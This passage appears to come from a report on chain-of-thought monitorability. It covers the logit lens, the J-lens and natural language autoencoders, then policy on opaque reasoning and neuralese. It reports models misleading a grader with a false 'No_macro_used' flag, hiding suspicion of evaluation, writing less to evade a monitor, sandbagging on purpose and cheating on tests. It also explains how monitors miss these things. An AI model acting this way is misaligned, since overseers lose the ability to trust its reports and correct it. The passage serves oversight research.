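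Each vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, so it could carry information in thousands of tiny weights that nobody would notice. Engels and colleagues erased the differences among all tokens with a probability below 3%, and the model did as well as before on maths, science and programming. This is better evidence than finding sensible words in a vector, because it shows that the model's performance doesn't depend on those differences.

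Most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text. Even in the earliest revisions, over 85% matched or resembled a token within ten places of the same position in the final text.

Reading every vector still doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units column. It sometimes wrote the 3, calculated the next numbers from it, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text therefore left out a digit that the later numbers depended on.

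On OpenAI's tests, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4. But Engels and colleagues attribute much of its readability to its design, which pulls the vectors towards the vectors for words. They warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning on final answers, could make such vectors much more opaque.

### The J-lens

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where a vector may represent a concept differently from the way the final layer does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measure how a small change to an activation would change the model's final-layer vectors:

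$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The resulting matrix, $J_\ell$, converts a vector from layer $\ell$ into the final layer's terms. Then norm rescales the vector, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens.

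The output is again a ranked list of tokens, but these are words the activation makes the model more likely to use at some point, not necessarily next. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order in successive layers.

The researchers tested whether the words affect the model's answers by swapping one for another inside the activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens. When they replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

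Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts in the J-lens to a global workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The J-lens words account for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, but they have a large effect on what it can report. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part that a few J-lens words could express and a remainder. When they swapped the J-lens part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

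Other tasks didn't depend on this part of the activations. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
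| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, so a word can appear there without contributing to the answer. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. They appeared only when the question required a count. An overseer with a J-lens would therefore be more likely to catch a multi-step plan than a harmful habit that the model carries out automatically.

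The lens has still revealed concepts that the models didn't write. In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these concepts could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The basic method is limited to concepts that fit into a single token. In a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, the researcher Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

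### Describing an activation in sentences

A list of words doesn't say how they are related. "Reward", "even" and "test" could mean that the model wants a reward, expects one or has merely read about one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get whole sentences by training two copies of the model to work together:

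1. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately.

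They score the match as

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt version and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. In early experiments without this step, some descriptions became garbled even as the score improved.

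The descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program that set "No_macro_used" to true. The model wrote nothing about its reasons, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

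Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They described its activations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), but both were about designing evaluations. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, however, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own text. The suspicious passage was a small part of a long response, so 50 random points could easily miss it.

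Describing one activation takes around 500 tokens, so describing every point in a transcript becomes impractical when the transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many agents produce longer transcripts.

### When a fluent description is wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. In one case, the description included a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the text, which was about Korean historical records, never named that work. Training didn't make false claims about the text less common. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers could find these patterns only by comparing the descriptions with the text. They have no similar record of what the model was thinking, which is what they want to learn from the descriptions.

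A verbalizer's text can allow accurate reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "honest" whenever an activation represented deception, and "deceptive" whenever it represented honesty. If the reconstructor learned the same reversal, it would rebuild the activations perfectly, but a human reader would get every case wrong. The translation rule of Andreas and colleagues guards against this by comparing how people and networks use their messages in the same situations. A natural language autoencoder is tied to ordinary meanings mainly because it starts from a model already trained on English text.

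Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the descriptions' exact wording and order probably contain little hidden information. But this check would not catch the reversal of "honest" and "deceptive", because a faithful French translation would preserve it.

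A description can also score high while omitting something important. A score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and the concepts in Claude's "workspace" account for at most a tenth, so a description with that score could in principle omit all of them. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible thought from the topic instead of reading it from the activation.

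A better check is to change the activation and test whether the output changes as predicted. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description. They added the difference between these two activations to the model's real activation, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

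The edit might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. This test would also show if the descriptions had "honest" and "deceptive" reversed, because editing a description to make the model more honest would then make it less honest.

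Even a successful edit confirms only one part of a description, in one context. A failed edit is ambiguous, because the model may store the same information in other layers or at other positions. Comparing the description with results from another method can help. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method that traces connections between features confirmed this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and wasn't planning to deceive anyone. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on their judgement of what "deception" meant there, which the other method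 did not test.

### Security without reading the model

Mickens argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) that security should not depend on reading a model's language at all. The argument applies both to the words a model writes and to the words researchers extract from its activations, because either can be an unreliable guide to its computation. If Mickens is right, better translation would make monitoring more useful but wouldn't guarantee safety.

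The alternative is to enforce limits from outside, whatever the model is thinking. A company could run a coding agent on a machine with no network connection, or have ordinary software block any message that contains customer records, however good the agent's reason for sending it. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of applications that delegate decisions to AI models, similarly recommends keeping a model's judgements separate from the enforcement of mandatory security rules. It suggests that developers test this separation by deliberately feeding in wrong judgements. If the rules still hold, they don't depend on the model being right or well-meaning.

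Such limits work best when someone can say in advance what must never happen. They cannot reveal misbehaviour that consists entirely of permitted actions, such as planting a subtle bug or failing a safety test on purpose. These are largely the cases in which a monitor learns little from a model's actions and most needs to know the model's reasons.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats reading a model's internals as one of several layers of defence. It cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who used activations to detect deceptive behaviour that developers had deliberately trained into a model and that standard tests can miss. Such a detector gives a score instead of a description, so nobody has to interpret its wording. But it detects only what its designers chose to look for, whereas the descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states pointed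 to a problem with Russian that nobody had thought to check for.

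## Whether developers should keep reasoning in words

No method of translating activations can yet replace a readable chain of thought, so developers can learn less about a model when its reasoning becomes unreadable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, recommends that "all else equal" developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long series of steps, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals. But all else is rarely equal, because developers usually consider a new architecture when they expect it to perform better or cost less.

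### What the 2025 paper asked for

Korbak and colleagues don't call for a ban on reasoning in vectors. They ask developers to do three things:

- **Measure monitorability.** Tests could cover how readable a chain of thought is, how much a model can do without one, whether changing the chain changes the answer, and how often monitors catch agents that misbehave in a simulation.
- **Publish the results.** Developers should report them in system cards, along with the methods and their limitations, for as long as the tests prove useful.
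- **Weigh the results.** Developers should consider them alongside other tests when they decide whether to train or release a model.

Korbak and colleagues give examples of such decisions. A developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training might release an earlier version instead. A developer that adopts an architecture without a readable chain of thought should explain the decision in the system card. But if rewarding the reasoning steps made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, a developer could reasonably do so. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods like this one.

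They also leave open how much monitorability is enough. A monitor's accuracy doesn't settle this, because one that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again. And a monitor that performs well in ordinary tests may fail against a model trying to evade it.

They also take no position on showing the raw chain of thought to users. Users could report problems, but the company would then feel pressure to make the reasoning look good. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure for this reason.

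### What developers have done since

OpenAI has largely met the first two requests. It published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025, and nine months later it reported Astra's results on those tests even though they were unfavourable. Anthropic's system cards include scores for how hard Claude's reasoning is to follow, and researchers at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth as a measure. Staff from all three companies signed the 2025 paper as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their employers.

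It is harder to tell whether developers give monitorability enough weight. OpenAI described the decrease in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability as "substantial" but released the model anyway, arguing that Astra respected security and safety restrictions better than Sol. It also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involves tools, which requires significant computing power. OpenAI made a real attempt to weigh the loss of monitorability against Astra's reported improvements in behavior. But some of the evidence for those improvements came from reading Astra's chain of thought, so the loss also weakens the case for release.

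OpenAI could perhaps have used a version of Astra from earlier in training, as the 2025 paper suggests. Astra's control over its own reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, so an earlier version would presumably have had less of it, but would probably also have been less capable.

After the first reports about Astra's design, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", as Kahn reports. The 2025 paper recommends that developers consider the effect of a new architecture and explain their choice, but it sets no redline. Astra still writes a chain of thought that monitors can use. Pachocki, who signed the paper, said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

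OpenAI has also tried to keep to its rule against training the reasoning directly. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why the company can nevertheless rely less and less on monitoring:

- Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary it wants to protect.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
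- Models can do more without writing anything down.

Only the first of these directly concerns what OpenAI chooses to train. A developer could follow the rule perfectly and still lose the ability to monitor its models as they became more capable.

Several Chinese developers release their models' weights, so outsiders can check some things without asking them. Redwood Research calculated that Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has significantly more opaque serial depth per layer than a standard transformer, and calls the design changes responsible "somewhat concerning". DeepSeek trained R1 with a language reward, giving up a little performance for readable text. But neither fact shows what these companies would do if a much less readable design offered a large advantage.

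### The case against a firm rule

The most obvious objection to requiring models to reason in words is that it could make them less efficient. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which experimental agents exchanged vectors instead of text. They finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text, generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens and were up to 14.6% more accurate. If large commercial models could save as much, a rule requiring text would make them much less efficient. But looped models have shown much smaller savings in fair comparisons, so the loss in efficiency depends on which designs the rule forbids.

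Kahn mentions, as another commercial attraction, that hidden reasoning makes a model harder to distil. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, and American companies have accused Chinese companies of using their models' chains of thought in this way. But a developer can keep the reasoning in words and hide the text. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning, and Pachocki gives protection against distillation as a secondary reason for doing so.

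Falling behind could also reduce safety. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against attacks by other AI systems. A company could use the same argument to justify giving up readable reasoning. Pachocki doesn't use it that way, and warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

A different objection is that readable text doesn't guarantee useful monitoring. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and had a monitor read only its chain of thought. The monitor caught every successful attack when Astra didn't know it was being monitored. When a message mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed many more attacks. Astra carried out some of the successful attacks without any written reasoning. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous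 knowledge wrongly and avoid detection. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

A developer could therefore obey a rule that required reasoning in words and still learn little from them. This is a good reason for the rule to require monitorability instead of language. It is a weaker reason to give up reasoning in words, because a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack on the decoy, and the chain of thought remains useful when a model isn't trying to hide anything.

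A ban on looped models would be particularly hard to defend, because it would still allow ordinary models of equal depth. Redwood Research accepts that a looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, but notes that even doubling a model's depth by looping would match years of growth in the depth of ordinary models. A limit on depth would apply equally to both designs and also cover later increases in the number of loops.

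### Why one company may not hold out alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each keep their model's reasoning readable or switch to a cheaper design that is harder to read. To use invented numbers, switching earns a developer 3 points, but every switch also takes 2 points from each developer, because a serious accident with either company's model would hurt them both.

| | B keeps words | B switches |
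|---|---|---|
| **A keeps words** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| **A switches** | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If developer B keeps reasoning in words, developer A gets 1 by switching and 0 by not switching. If B switches, A gets −1 by switching and −2 by not switching. A therefore does better by switching in either case, and so does B. They both end up with −1, although they would both have had 0 if they had kept reasoning in words, and people can no longer oversee either model as well as before.

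More generally, let *g* be the gain from switching, *c* the cost that each switch imposes on every developer, and *n* the number of developers. They all switch, and all end up worse off, if

$$c < g < nc$$

With a cost of 2, this happens if the gain is between 2 and 4 for two developers, or between 2 and 10 for five, so having more competitors makes the problem harder to avoid.

The example assumes that a developer that switches suffers no more from the lost oversight than its rival. But a company that can't monitor its own model may suffer most. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit how fast AI can progress. If the lost oversight took 4 points from the developer that switched, instead of 2, neither developer would switch.

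The example also assumes that the gain from switching doesn't depend on what the rival does. Suppose instead that switching earns only 1 point while the rival keeps reasoning in words, but 3 once the rival has switched, because by then the company is losing customers. Each developer would then keep reasoning in words as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and a false rumour could make both switch. Pachocki seems to have worried about something like this after the first reports about Astra. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

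Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, applies the competitive argument to AI safety in general. In *AI safety can't wait*, Smith (2026) calls for AI to remain under human control. According to a Korean news report, *AI 에이전트, 인간은 이해 못하는 '신경어'로 소통 시작* (정, 2026), he argues that a company that delays a product to check its safety will fall behind rivals that do not. In *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, Giella (2026) quotes him describing the result as "a system that no one within it controls".

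In the first example, a penalty of more than 1 point for switching would make both developers keep reasoning in words. But enforcing it would require a way to tell who had switched. This is why Daniel Kokotajlo asked for "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will when he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

### What each proposal would measure

Redwood Research has the most detailed proposal. It wants companies to disclose the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This would include models used only for internal research, partly because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has invested much in it. Outside evaluators could check these disclosures without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false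 claims. A company could also reveal less about the design by reporting its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's.

Depth doesn't measure whether the written reasoning makes sense, and it can miss agents that share parts of their stored activations, since this may add very little depth. Redwood Research therefore proposes stress tests, in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. Evaluators would first train the model to hide the harmful task, because a model that was only instructed to hide it might deliberately hide it badly. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would change its mind.

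The monitorability results companies already publish in system cards are more direct evidence, but outsiders can't easily check them. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra, didn't finish testing how monitorable it was as an agent, and made no claim about its overall monitorability. A model might also behave differently in the tests. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on a coding test, the monitor caught less of its cheating. Astra couldn't make itself more monitorable on request, which is reassuring, but a model could also mislead its developers by writing openly in tests and saying less elsewhere.

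OpenAI has also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The exception is sensible, because readable reasoning matters less if developers have another way to check that a model behaves well. But as the technology site Gizmodo pointed out, OpenAI didn't explain how it would define the limit. Without a figure, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Pachocki goes further, writing that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

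According to Scribner, Microsoft's draft code of conduct prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. A prohibition is easier to understand than a score, but it needs a precise definition of neuralese. Every language model computes in vectors between tokens, so the definition has to specify how much of this is allowed, and whether drifted text or ordinary words with private meanings also count. Smith has said that agents are already starting to communicate in neuralese, but Scribner notes that Smith didn't identify any of them or say how common this is.

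Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must already send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market, according to TNW. The report covers the company's evaluations, its measures to reduce risk and any reports from outside evaluators. It must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that people outside the company can judge it.

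Five samples can reveal a badly designed test, but they will probably miss rare misbehaviour. If a model hides its motives in one attempt out of every hundred, five random samples have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including such a case. Readers can also learn little about monitorability from samples that omit the chain of thought.

| Proposal | What it would measure | Who could check it |
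|---|---|---|
| Depth disclosure (Redwood Research) | How long a hidden computation could be | Outside evaluators, or anyone if the model is open |
| System card results (Korbak and colleagues) | How well monitors detect known behaviour | Outsiders with access to the model and its raw reasoning |
| A limit on further loss (OpenAI) | Monitorability, against a threshold not defined in the system card | Nobody outside OpenAI without a published threshold |
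| A ban on neuralese (Microsoft) | Whether models reason or communicate in vectors | Someone with access to the architecture |
| EU Model Report (TNW) | A company's evaluations and safeguards | The AI Office |

The proposals could work together. A limit on depth would be easy to apply before training starts, and tests of monitorability could show whether the finished model's reasoning is useful to a monitor. But most of the proposals are voluntary, and in the example with two developers, a voluntary promise doesn't change the payoffs. Pachocki wants governments or international bodies to turn the companies' own safety commitments into mandatory standards, with outside auditors helping to enforce them.

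Smith wants the US Congress to pass a comprehensive AI safety law in the first half of 2027. The most relevant of the five measures Giella lists is government evaluation of the most advanced models, which could include tests of monitorability. The Trump administration opposes new regulation, arguing that it could weaken American companies against China. 정 reports that some critics accuse the companies that led the race of trying to pass responsibility for safety to the government. An American law would also solve only part of the competitive problem, because developers elsewhere could still switch.
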